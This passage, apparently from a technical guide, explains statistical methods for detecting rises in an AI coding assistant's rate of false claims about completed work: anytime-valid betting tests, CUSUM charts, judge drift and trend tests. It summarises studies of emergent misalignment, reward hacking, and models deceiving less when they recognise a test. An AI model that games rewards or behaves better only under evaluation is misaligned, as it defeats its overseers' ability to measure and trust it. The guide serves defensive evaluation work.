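The choice of suspected rate also affects which increases the alarm can detect. Here, the total grows on average only when the true rate is above 0.72%, so an increase from 0.5% to 0.7% may never trigger the alarm.

In practice, the baseline is an estimate, and errors in it can cause false alarms. Suppose the developer found 25 false claims in 5,000 samples and set $p_0$ to 0.5%, but the assistant's true base rate was 0.65%. (At that rate, 5,000 samples would contain 25 or fewer false claims about 11% of the time.) The alarm would then go off nearly 40% of the time even if the assistant never changed.

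The developer can avoid this by sampling the old and new checkpoints side by side and scoring only the events, as the conditional binomial test does. If the rate has doubled, each event has a two-in-three chance of coming from the new checkpoint, instead of one in two. An event from the new checkpoint therefore adds $\ln(4/3)=0.288$ to the total, one from the old checkpoint subtracts 0.405, and non-events leave the total unchanged. The total takes about 53 events to reach 3.00, or roughly 3,500 samples from each checkpoint. Not knowing the baseline more than doubles the samples needed from the new checkpoint and requires an equal number from the old one.

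### Betting against "no change"

Wald's test is an early example of an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm probability stays below its limit however often the developer looks. The modern explanation of these tests is a betting game. A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. In the running case, each false claim doubles the bettor's money and each honest report reduces it by 0.5%. If the rate of false claims is still 0.5%, the expected gain is zero, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The developer can stop whenever the money reaches 20 units. The running total in Wald's test is the logarithm of the money.

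This freedom reduces power when the number of samples is fixed. *Anytime Validity is Free* (Koning and van Meer, 2025) compares tests of whether 100 normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1 have a true mean of 0 or 0.3. The ordinary test detects the difference 91% of the time. Wald's test detects it 79% of the time when the correct alternative is specified in advance, and 47% when the alternative has to be estimated from the data.

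Koning and van Meer show that a developer who sets a maximum sample size in advance can avoid this loss. Their method tracks the probability that the final test will raise the alarm, given the data so far and assuming the remaining samples come from an unchanged assistant. Suppose the developer plans 2,000 samples with a known base rate of 0.5% and will raise the alarm at 16 false claims, which gives a false-alarm rate just under 5% and about 84% power. If 12 false claims have appeared after 1,000 samples, an unchanged assistant would produce at least four more about 74% of the time, so the tracked probability has risen from 0.05 to 0.74. If the sixteenth false claim appears at sample 1,500, the probability is 1 and the developer can stop, because later honest reports can't reduce the count.

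The developer could also stop at a value between 0 and 1, such as 0.74, and use it as the significance level for a follow-up test on fresh samples. The overall false-alarm rate would still be at most 5%. If the base rate is unknown, the developer has to compute the value for every plausible base rate and take the lowest, so uncertainty about the baseline again slows detection.

### An auditing test for behavioural shift

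Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, apply the betting game to two versions of a language model. They designed the test for companies that keep fine-tuning a model after release and for regulators that can reach it only through its programming interface. It works as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to the original model and the current one.
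2. Score both replies for the behaviour of interest, from 0 to 1. Call the scores $b$ and $b'$.
3. Bet on the difference using a small neural network $\phi$, trained only on earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart.
4. Update the bettor's money, $W$, and raise the alarm if it reaches 20. Otherwise, retrain the network and continue.

The update is

$$W_t=W_{t-1}\times\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

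The tolerance $\epsilon$ is the largest difference between the two sets of scores that the auditor will accept, measured by how far such a network could separate them. When $\epsilon$ is zero, the test checks for any change.

Richter and colleagues set the tolerance to zero and tested three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. They made ten altered checkpoints of each model by fine-tuning away its safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the checkpoints closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 samples. When both sets of replies came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% in runs of 4,000 samples.

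They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of ordinary tasks and tried a range of tolerances. The lowest was the distance produced by changing only the model's sampling settings. At low tolerances the test flagged all five versions every time, and it stopped flagging them as the tolerance approached the real difference. The version fine-tuned on describing code, detecting stereotypes and altering sentences was the most toxic, even more so than a comparison model trained to refuse less. In two settings where the tolerance should have permitted the change, the test still raised 3 alarms in 24 runs. If the false-alarm rate were really 5%, three or more alarms would occur about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a fault.

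In a translation test, the tolerance was the difference that adding worked examples to the prompt made to Llama 3's scores. In a comparison with a specialised multilingual model, the test raised an alarm in nearly every run after only 100 samples.

The claim that hundreds of prompts are enough does not hold for rare deception. A toxicity score between 0 and 1 gives some information about every reply, but a yes-or-no deception score is nearly always "no". Ignoring the tolerance, the bettor's money then changes only when exactly one of the two models deceives. The best bet on a doubling of the deception rate multiplies the money by 4/3 or 2/3 each time this happens, which makes this equivalent to the side-by-side test described above. The coding assistant's developer would therefore need about 3,500 prompts on average, and more while the network learned how to bet.

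Tolerating a rise also requires more prompts here, because the formula divides the money by $e^{\epsilon}$ on every prompt, including the 98.5% on which neither checkpoint makes a false claim. If the largest bet allowed is a third of the money, tolerating a rise of 0.1 percentage points increases the average number of prompts needed from 3,500 to about 5,700.

Richter and colleagues note that their test isn't designed for changes confined to a few unusual prompts, such as hidden triggers, and that it needs a trustworthy scoring function, which they consider an open problem for deception.

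### A chart that resets at zero

Wald's test suits a change that is either present from the start or absent throughout, but a deployed model's rate may hold steady for months and then rise. After 100,000 samples at a rate of 0.5%, the running total would be around −155. If the rate then doubled, the total would need about 81,000 more samples to reach the threshold of 3.00.

A CUSUM chart (short for cumulative sum) uses the same increments but never lets the total fall below zero:

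$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+w_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is 0.693 for an event and −0.00504 for a non-event. The reset prevents earlier good behaviour from offsetting later bad behaviour. Hospitals use such charts to monitor surgeons, as *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* describes.

A chart that runs for ever will eventually raise a false alarm, so a 5% limit no longer makes sense. The developer instead chooses the average run length, the average number of samples before a false alarm when nothing has changed. The price is the detection delay, the average number of samples between a real change and the alarm. For the coding assistant, starting from zero when the rate doubles, the approximate figures are:

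| Alarm line | Samples between false alarms | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 13,500 | 1,170 |
| 4.85 | 100,000 | 2,110 |
| 7.12 | 1,000,000 | 3,270 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer delays detection by only about 1,200 more samples. A developer who scores 1,000 responses a day and sets the alarm threshold at 4.85 would get a false alarm about once every 100 days and would detect a doubling in the rate of deceptive responses after about two days.

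Those figures assume a known baseline and a steady mix of requests. The R package in *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) includes a risk-adjusted version of the chart for hospitals, where some patients are more likely to do badly than others. The developer could give each kind of request its own baseline and check whether the odds of a false claim have doubled. On a risky request with a base rate of 8%, a false claim adds 0.616 to the chart and an honest report subtracts 0.077. On an ordinary request with a base rate of 0.1%, a false claim adds 0.692 and an honest report subtracts 0.001. This adjustment means that a month with more risky requests doesn't push the chart up by itself.

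The calculation also assumes that responses are independent. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed models with methods from industrial quality control, but warns that users, tools and earlier replies influence later responses. One user who keeps repeating an impossible request could elicit eight false claims in a single conversation, enough to raise the chart from zero to above 4.85. Scoring each conversation once, as deceptive or not, removes that problem, but it changes the base rate and therefore the chart's increments.

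The betting game extends to these charts. In one version, a new bettor joins at every sample with 1 unit of money, and the chart plots either the richest bettor's money (the CUSUM version) or the bettors' total money (the Shiryaev–Roberts version). Setting the alarm at 100,000 units in either version guarantees an average of at least 100,000 samples between false alarms. This guarantee is far too cautious for the CUSUM version, where it puts the alarm line at 11.5 (the natural log of 100,000) instead of 4.85 and raises the delay from 2,110 samples to about 5,500. The Shiryaev–Roberts version's actual average is much closer to the guaranteed 100,000 samples.

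*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach when nobody knows in advance what will change. The method keeps updating its estimate of the change, in some versions by using a language model to propose concepts to check. This could reveal a kind of deception that no existing scoring rule covers. On three real data sets, the adaptive charts detected changes faster than fixed charts with the same false-alarm rate.

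They estimate normal behaviour from a calibration set and report that 30 examples were enough in their experiments. For the coding assistant, 30 responses would contain no false claims 86% of the time. The chart would then treat any false claim as abnormal, and a bet on false claims could never lose, so a false alarm would be certain. The guarantee holds only as the calibration set grows, and rare events require a very large set.

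### Watching the gap between events

When events are rare, a monthly rate discards information about when they happened. A g-chart instead plots the number of cases between one event and the next. *The problem with dichotomizing quality improvement measures*, a study of anaesthesia records, notes that a g-chart doesn't restart each month and so may show a change sooner.

A single short gap is very weak evidence. The assistant's false claims are on average 200 responses apart at baseline and 100 apart after a doubling, but individual gaps vary widely. Even the strictest rule, which raises an alarm only when two consecutive responses are both false claims, gives a false alarm about every 40,000 responses and takes about 10,000 to detect the doubling. A CUSUM with the same rate of false alarms takes about 1,700, because it combines the evidence from many gaps. It rises when a gap is shorter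 than about 139 responses and falls when a gap is longer.

Charts that test each observation separately show the same weakness on industrial data. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies one such chart and a CUSUM chart to the times between escalator faults and the times taken to repair them. The CUSUM chart had crossed a very strict alarm threshold by the sixteenth observation. The other chart never raised an alarm, even at a setting that allowed a false alarm every 50 observations.

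*Prospective monitoring of imaging guideline adherence by physicians in a surgical collaborative* used simulations to compare charts for detecting a rise in unnecessary bone scans. A chart of each quarter's rate took an average of 23.0 quarters to detect the rise, compared with 6.7 for a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart and 5.5 for a moving average that gives recent data more weight (EWMA). Whether CUSUM or EWMA is faster depends on how the developer tunes them and on the size of the change, but both accumulate evidence across periods, unlike the quarterly chart.

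### Sudden steps and slow drifts

A CUSUM works best when the rate jumps straight to the level the chart was designed to detect. If the rate instead climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1% over 50,000 samples, the chart doesn't start to rise on average until the rate passes 0.72%, after about 22,000 samples. Designing the chart to detect a rate of 0.75% lowers that point to 0.62%, but makes it slower to react to large jumps. Gomon, Putter and colleagues (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, regard the need to specify the increase in advance as a drawback of most charts for patient survival, and developed a chart that estimates the increase from the data. A developer could also run two or three charts designed for different increases, with a higher alarm line on each to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

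Slow drift is easiest to miss when the point of comparison also changes. If the rate climbs steadily from 0.5% to 1% over a year of monthly checkpoints, each checkpoint is less than 0.05 percentage points worse than the one before, a difference too small to detect with a practical number of samples. Re-estimating the baseline from last month's traffic hides the drift in the same way. The developer should therefore keep a fixed reference sample from the start.

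When a rate drifts across a series of checkpoints, a single test of the slope is much more powerful than many separate comparisons. If the rate rises in a straight line from 0.5% to 1% over twelve checkpoints, the slope test reaches 80% power with about 2,000 samples per checkpoint, while Bonferroni-corrected comparisons require 8,200. But if the whole rise happened at the last checkpoint, the slope test would usually miss it.

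### Dating the change after an alarm

After an alarm, the developer will want to know when the rate rose, so they can match the date to a release, a new tool or a change to the judge. The last time the CUSUM was at zero is an obvious but biased estimate, because chance events also move the chart. Even at a steady 0.5%, the chart is above zero about 70% of the time, so its final climb will often have started before the real change, which makes the estimate too early. A chance run of few events after the change can also return the chart to zero and make the estimate too late.

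The alarm also distorts the estimated size of the change. If it goes off 1,000 samples after the last zero, with the line at 4.85, that stretch must contain at least 15 false claims, an observed rate of at least 1.5%, even if the underlying rate is only 1%. An ordinary confidence interval is calculated as if the developer had chosen the stretch in advance, so it is too narrow and usually too high.

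Saha and Ramdas (2025), in *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization*, prove that no method can give a fully reliable interval for the date of a change if the chart is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. When an alarm is false, the change has not happened yet, so every date up to the alarm is wrong. They instead construct intervals that contain the true date with a stated probability, given that the alarm was genuine.

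The method tests every possible date for the change. It rejects a date as too late if the samples just before it already fit the new rate, and as too early if the samples just after it still fit the old one. The interval consists of the dates it does not reject. Because the alarm affects which data are analysed, the method also simulates how often a chart on unchanged data would reach each date without an alarm, and it requires stronger evidence to reject dates that few such charts would reach. It works with any alarm rule, but the basic version requires the old rate to be known.

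In simulations where the intervals were meant to contain the true date of the change 90% of the time, those from an earlier method built around the last zero did so after only 77% to 84% of genuine alarms. Intervals from Saha and Ramdas's method did so after 90% to 92%, and were slightly shorter. When they also counted false alarms, and the change came after 500 observations, the figure for their method dropped to between 51% and 55%. The interval therefore doesn't help the developer decide whether the alarm was genuine.

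In their simplest simulation, the interval was nearly as wide as the detection delay. If the same is true for the coding assistant, the developer could tell when a doubling happened to within one or two thousand samples. At 1,000 scored responses a day, that is one or two days, which is often precise enough to identify a single release. At 1,000 a month, it is one or two months, which would leave several candidate releases.

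### Telling a changed model from a changed judge

All these charts track the judge's labels, so an update to the judge can raise the alarm as easily as a change in the model. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) studies this problem with automatic ratings of chatbot answers and summaries. Li first tests the common practice of comparing a moving window of recent scores with the baseline after every new observation, each time at an uncorrected 5% limit. In streams where nothing changed, this raised a false alarm 75% of the time for chatbot answers and 67% for summaries. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms for chatbot answers and 10 of 60 for summaries came before the change.

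Li's remedy, like rescoring a fixed set of old transcripts, relies on items that the product can't affect. People label these items, called anchors, in advance. At regular intervals the current judge rescores an anchor, and an anytime-valid test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. A second test tracks the scores of the product's new output. When both tests raise an alarm, the method attributes the change to the judge, unless the product test's alarm came first by more than a set number of items, called the guard window.

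The main experiments used streams of 1,200 items and scored one of 200 anchors after every fifth item. At item 300, Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash. Scoring the anchors detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically about 500 to 550 items later. False alarms occurred in 3% of unchanged streams. A Page–Hinkley test, which is closely related to the CUSUM, detected the switch in only 8% of runs on answers and 40% on summaries, with false-alarm rates of 8% and 3%. It also needed separate unchanged streams to set its alarm threshold.

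The method did not attribute the change of judge to the product in any of those runs, but they were an easy test, because the product test looked only for falling quality and a more lenient judge raises the scores. Li therefore also gave the original judge a stricter scoring prompt, which makes the product look worse. With a guard window of 300 items, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and, according to the results table, in all 120 on summaries.

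These results depend on scoring the anchors often enough. With 50 anchors, one after every twentieth item, the product test detected a large artificial change in the judge well before the anchor test did, so the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on chatbot answers. A verdict of "judge" doesn't rule out a decline in the product. In half of the 120 runs with the stricter prompt, the product had also got worse, but the method is designed to report only the judge. A developer who gets that verdict still has to restore or recalibrate the judge and rescore the recent output.

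For rare deception, the anchor set would have to be much larger. If the judge's false-positive rate rose from 1% to 1.5%, that could look like a doubling of the deception rate, but it would change only about one label among 200 honest anchors, compared with about 25 among 5,000. Scoring the same 200 again would add little information. The developer also needs deceptive anchors to detect a drop in the judge's sensitivity, and must replace both kinds as the assistant's style changes, because the judge's error rates can change too.

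## Deciding whether an apparent trend is real

Suppose the developer has tested six checkpoints of the coding assistant in training order, taking 2,000 independent samples from each and checking every flagged sample by hand. The counts of false claims are 9, 11, 10, 14, 15 and 21. The observed rate has risen from 0.45% to 1.05%, and the developer has to decide whether the sixth checkpoint is really worse than the first.

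### Testing the slope

The Cochran–Armitage test, the usual test for a trend in rates, measures how far the events lean towards the later checkpoints. The developer gives each checkpoint a position $t_i$ relative to the middle of the series, from −2.5 for the first to 2.5 for the sixth. With $x_i$ events from checkpoint $i$, $n$ samples per checkpoint and an overall rate $\bar p$ of 80 in 12,000, the test statistic is

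$$z=\frac{\sum_i t_i x_i}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\,n\sum_i t_i^2}}=\frac{38}{15.2}=2.5$$

The slope test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.013. Other reasonable tests give weaker evidence. A conditional binomial test comparing only the first and last checkpoints gives 0.043, and a general test for any difference among the six checkpoints, which ignores their order, gives 0.20. The slope test is best suited to a gradual rise, but its p-value is valid only if the developer chose that test before seeing the counts.

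The test also assumes that the counts vary no more than the binomial distribution predicts. Extra variation is called overdispersion. If conditions such as the server or a tool's software typically shifted each run's rate by another 0.18 percentage points, the variance of each count would be twice the binomial value. This would shrink $z$ by a factor of $\sqrt2$ to 1.8 and raise the p-value to about 0.08.

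The scatter of the six counts around a straight line gives a rough estimate of the true variance. Here the estimate is 0.28 times the binomial variance, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 2.3 times. Assuming twice the binomial variance is therefore pessimistic, but six counts can't rule it out. Null tests on an unchanged checkpoint give a better estimate. Neither method would reveal a steadily growing disturbance, such as judge drift, because it adds to the slope instead of the scatter.

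The developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by drawing fresh samples from the saved first and sixth checkpoints. If it runs both in the same sessions, most changes in test conditions will affect both and cancel out in the comparison. Since the developer expects a rise based on the first series, the one-sided test with 3,679 samples per checkpoint is appropriate. This is small enough that the developer can hold back the sixth checkpoint until the test is done.

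### Why the worst result usually looks milder on retest

If all six checkpoints had the same underlying rate of 0.67%, each would produce 13 events on average, but the highest of the six counts would average about 18. Retesting the checkpoint with the highest count would then give about 13 on average. This is called regression to the mean, and it happens because an extreme result is usually partly due to chance, which doesn't carry over to the retest.

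Singling out a checkpoint after seeing the results also distorts p-values. The sixth checkpoint produced 21 of the 80 events. If all six checkpoints were identical, one chosen in advance would have a 2% chance of producing at least that many, but the chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 12%.

Reliability, the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from real differences, gives a rough prediction for a retest:

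$$\text{expected retest}=\text{average}+R\,(\text{observed}-\text{average})$$

The six counts have a variance of 19.5, and sampling noise alone would give 13.2, so $R$ is about 0.32. The prediction for the sixth checkpoint is then 0.79%, compared with the observed rate of 1.05%. This estimate is very uncertain and ignores the order of the checkpoints. A straight line fitted to the series puts the sixth checkpoint at 0.94%, also below the observed rate.

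Kaplan's small pilot study compared models on seven kinds of behaviour after harmful fine-tuning, and Kaplan chose the two with the clearest shifts for the main study. In the pilot, the share of aligned answers about self-interest fell by about 18 points (interval 7 to 30). On newly written questions, it fell by 12 points (interval 8 to 17). The drop for the other behaviour, accepting human oversight, shrank much more, from about 16 points to less than 3.

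Choosing questions after seeing the answers has the same effect. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives an example from research on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. In the original study, by Betley and colleagues, 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards for their interesting results, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

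The developer should check the rise with fresh samples, preferably on new prompts, and estimate its size from those samples alone. Including the original counts would reintroduce part of the selection bias.

Selection also affects the planned sample size. By the two-sided formula, confirming the observed gap between 0.45% and 1.05% would take about 3,240 samples per checkpoint. If both rates moved towards the average as the reliability formula predicts, it would take about 29,300. The developer should plan for the smallest rise that would change the decision, here the doubling from 0.5% to 1%, rather than for either of these gaps.

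### A worse checkpoint or a worse training method

A confirmed rise shows that the sixth checkpoint deceives more often than the first, which is enough to justify holding it back. It doesn't show that the training method tends to cause deception, because all six checkpoints come from one training run and so are a single trial of the method. The result of a run also depends on its random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the order of the training data.

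Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each, and compared them with versions trained on secure code. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three did so with only one. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, lost 0.99 points on a 10-point alignment scale with one seed, which was not significant, and a significant 2.06 points with the other. A significant result with only one seed is, on its own, weak evidence that the seeds differ, because noise can easily put two similar effects on opposite sides of a significance threshold.

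The timing also varied. For Qwen3-235B, significant misalignment appeared after step 24 of 40 with one seed and after step 12 with the other. A developer who tested only at step 20 could have concluded that the training was safe or harmful, depending on the seed.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, report a much wider spread. They trained open models to misbehave in one of four ways, then applied several forms of consistency training. This teaches a model to respond consistently, often by fine-tuning it on its own answers. One form generates three answers by different procedures and trains the model on the one a separate model ranks highest. Over 25 runs, this form lowered the rate of reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task) by an average of 27.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points. It increased reward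 hacking in about a fifth of the runs.

Those runs used five models with five seeds each, so the standard deviation mixes differences between models with differences between seeds. The models seem to account for much of it. The same method lowered reward hacking by 61 points in Llama 3.1 8B and 45 in Mistral 7B, while in GPT-OSS-20B even the best of the methods that train on a model's own answers lowered it by less than one point. The developer therefore can't use the 28.6 points to estimate how much one model varies between seeds. That variation was small in Kaplan's experiments, where two versions of the same model, trained on entirely harmful data with different seeds, shifted by 12.1 and 12.4 points.

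The developer can allow for seeds by training several models with each method. If the underlying rates of models trained the same way have a standard deviation of $\tau$, and the developer trains $S$ models per method and takes $n$ samples from each, the variance of the difference between two methods is roughly

$$\frac{2}{S}\left[\tau^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right]$$

With $\tau=0.2$ points and one model per method, the standard error is at least 0.28 points however many samples the developer takes, so a rise of half a point is only 1.8 standard errors from zero. With four models per method, a t-test has about 80% power to detect that rise if sampling noise is small compared with $\tau$. If full training runs are too expensive, the developer can repeat the last fine-tuning stage with several seeds, although this measures only the random variation from that stage.

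### Changes in traffic and system prompts

After release, a model's rate of misbehaviour can change even though the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's production data to compare how much the rate of each kind of misbehaviour varied from week to week under one model with how much it changed when the next model replaced it. The median variation was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments. For the most changeable categories, those above the 75th percentile, the variation between deployments was larger.

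This comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during the deployments, so some of the weekly variation may reflect the company's own changes. Weekly counts of rare misbehaviours are also small. The GPT-5.2 data contain about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks, so a misbehaviour found in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear only once or twice a week, and sampling noise may explain part of its variation. Even so, a rise from one month to the next is poor evidence on its own that a new model is worse.

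To separate the causes, the developer can have both models reply to both sets of conversations, using the same system prompt throughout. Suppose the production rate was 0.5% with the old model in January and 1% with the new one in June, and the four combinations give:

| | January conversations | June conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| New model | 0.6% | 1.0% |

On the same conversations, the new model is only 0.1 or 0.2 points worse than the old one, so most of the half-point rise comes from changes in what users asked. Another run with the old system prompt would isolate the prompt's effect.

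The June conversations also differ because they contain earlier replies by the new model. A randomised comparison avoids this problem. The developer keeps the old model running for a small random share of users for a few weeks after the release, so both models receive the same mix of requests at the same time.

### When a falling rate means better test recognition

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the effect on the measured rate is easy to calculate. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, $d_a$ its deception rate in those runs and $d_u$ its rate in the others. The measured rate is

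$$p=a\,d_a+(1-a)\,d_u$$

Suppose the model deceives in 0.1% of the runs that it recognises as tests and in 2% of the rest. If it recognises 20% of the runs as tests, the measured rate is 1.62%. If a later checkpoint recognises 70%, the measured rate falls to 0.67%, but users still encounter deception at about 2% because their requests rarely look like tests.

Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation far more often in tests than in real use. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of scheming tests, but in only 0.018% of production conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Nearly all the remarks in the scheming tests came from one of the 15 datasets, where the rate was 43.7%. The rate in the other 14 combined was about 1.8%, still roughly 100 times the production rate.

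A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. The researchers showed complete records to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classified at least 98.9% of the records in every group of tests as evaluations, along with 5.4% of production conversations. This measures whether the model can tell the difference when asked, not whether it does so during a task or changes its behaviour as a result.

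It is harder to establish whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 deceived less often when it recognised a test. After Apollo tightened its scoring, the correlation between recognition and deception across 3,110 samples was weak but still significant (r = −0.051, p = 0.004), and it came from differences between test environments. Within individual environments there was generally no significant relationship, and in one the correlation was positive (r = 0.271). Apollo attributes this exception to the model reasoning more deeply about the ethical conflict when it went on to deceive.

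A made-up example shows how pooling can create such a correlation. Each of these environments has 1,000 runs, and within each one the model deceives equally often whether or not it mentions a test:

| | Runs that mention a test | Deceptive | Runs that don't | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test | 400 | 4 (1%) | 600 | 6 (1%) |
| Realistic test | 20 | 2 (10%) | 980 | 98 (10%) |
| Both together | 420 | 6 (1.4%) | 1,580 | 104 (6.6%) |

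In the pooled figures, models appear to deceive less when they recognise a test, but only because the environment that is obviously a test happens to provoke little deception. Comparing runs within the same environment removes that error. It still can't prove that recognition has no effect, since a model may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo proposes testing this more directly, either by making versions of an environment that look more or less like a test, or by inserting and suppressing thoughts about testing in the model's reasoning.

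Kaplan cites evidence for and against the view that models behave differently when they think they are being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it behave in a test as it did with real users. Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested.

If the coding assistant's deception rate falls, the developer can use similar evidence to distinguish greater honesty from better recognition:

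| Evidence | If the assistant is more honest | If it only recognises tests better |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in real or simulated ordinary traffic | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Rate on versions that look less like tests | Falls | Falls less, or not at all |
| Rate when the developer suppresses recognition | Stays low | Returns towards the old rate |
| Remarks about testing | Need not change | Usually increase |

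The last row is the weakest evidence, because training can also change what a model writes in its reasoning. The first row is the most useful for everyday false claims, but it is less useful for high-stakes deception, since ordinary traffic rarely contains the situations that would provoke it. Both explanations may also be partly true, in which case the rate falls in ordinary traffic, but by less than in tests.

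### A change that appears only with reasoning off

The reasoning setting can hide a change completely. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers. The table shows how much less often each version gave the aligned answer to questions about self-interest than a version trained only on correct advice, in percentage points:

| Harmful share of the training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
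|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |

When 75% of its training data was harmful, the model looked unchanged if it reasoned before answering but had shifted by 30 points if it didn't. On medical questions it had not seen in training, the same version gave harmful answers 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

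A little reasoning hid most of the shift. In a separate experiment with the same version, the shift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 after 256 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, even though most runs hit that limit before the model had finished thinking. The model did not seem to be concealing bad intentions, since only 6 of 349 replies combined misaligned reasoning with an aligned answer. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that reasoning allows the model's original safety training to take effect again.

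How Kaplan handled unfinished replies also affected the result. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again. When Kaplan instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, the version with 75% harmful data shifted by 4.4 points. A developer who discards unfinished runs may be removing the ones most likely to show a problem.

These results come from one small model and from behaviours other than deception, so reasoning settings may affect false claims of completed work differently. But many products let users shorten or switch off reasoning, so the developer should test both checkpoints at every setting the product offers and compare them only at the same setting.

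### Reporting that nothing changed

A non-significant result is more informative with an equivalence bound, which shows which changes the data rule out. The bound is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval for the change. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the developer makes two claims, each with a 5% risk of error. The first is that the rate did not rise by more than the bound, and the second is that it did not fall by more than the bound.

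Suppose 10,000 samples from each of two checkpoints contain 50 and 55 false claims. The observed rise is 0.05 points, and the 90% interval runs from −0.12 to 0.22, so the bound is ±0.22 points. The developer can say that the rate has not doubled. With 500 samples each and counts of 2 and 3, the interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, and the bound is about ±0.9 points. That result is equally non-significant, but it is compatible with a rate that has more than tripled. (With so few events the interval is only approximate, and a method designed for small counts would be better.)

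The developer should decide before testing how large a change is acceptable. If the assistant's true rate stays at 0.5%, about 3,400 samples per checkpoint give an 80% chance of showing that any change is smaller than 0.5 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 0.25 points requires about 13,600 samples per checkpoint.

An equivalence bound applies only to the conditions of the test. With reasoning on, Kaplan's version trained on 75% harmful data was within ±3 points of the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off there was a 30-point shift. The ±3-point bound also leaves out differences of up to about 3 points between servers, and Kaplan did not set a standard for "no effect" before measuring. For the coding assistant, a bound of ±3 points would be useless because it would allow a rise from 0.5% to 3.5%.

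### How much to believe a significant result

A p-value of 0.013 doesn't mean that the trend has a 98.7% chance of being real. That chance also depends on how plausible a rise was beforehand:

$$\text{odds after the data}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{the rate doubled})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no change})}$$

Given a total of 80 events, the six counts are about 18 times as probable if the rate rose in equal steps to double its starting value as if it stayed constant. If the variance is twice the binomial value, they are about 4 times as probable.

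Past releases offer a rough starting point. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the production rates that Williams and colleagues report at least doubled in 5 of 20 categories, or 25%. Some of those increases rest on few events or may reflect changes in traffic, so the figure is probably too high for neighbouring checkpoints. The table gives the probability of a doubling after the data, assuming that the rate either doubled or stayed constant:

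| Probability before the data | With binomial variance | With twice that variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 18% |
| 25% | 86% | 59% |
| 50% | 95% | 81% |

Fresh samples can settle most of this disagreement. A one-sided test with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate is 16 times as likely to give a significant result after a doubling as when nothing has changed. A significant result would raise the 59% in the table to about 96%, and a non-significant one would lower it to about 23%. With 10% power, a significant result would be only twice as likely after a doubling, and would raise the 59% to about 74%.

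These calculations assume that the rise in the counts isn't due to judge drift, which a confirmation with the same judge would only repeat.

### The checks in order

The developer can work through the possible explanations in this order, starting with those that take the least effort to rule out:

1. Make sure that every checkpoint received the same prompts, system prompt, tools, sampling settings and reasoning setting, and that unfinished runs were treated alike.
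2. Rescore all the saved transcripts with one frozen judge, and have people check the flags.
3. Run the test chosen before the results came in, and correct for any other checkpoints or behaviours tested alongside it.
4. Compare the result with null tests, and widen the intervals if an unchanged model varies more than the formula predicts.
5. Draw fresh samples from the first and last checkpoints on new prompts, running both in the same sessions, and estimate the size of the change from these samples alone.
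6. If the change appeared in production, run both models on the same conversations with the same system prompt.
7. Repeat the comparison at each reasoning setting that the product offers.
8. Check whether the change also appears in simulated traffic and in versions of the test that look more realistic, especially if the rate has fallen.
9. Before blaming or crediting a training method, train several models with different seeds for each method.
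10. Report the change with its interval or, if there was no detectable change, report the equivalence bound and the conditions under which it holds.
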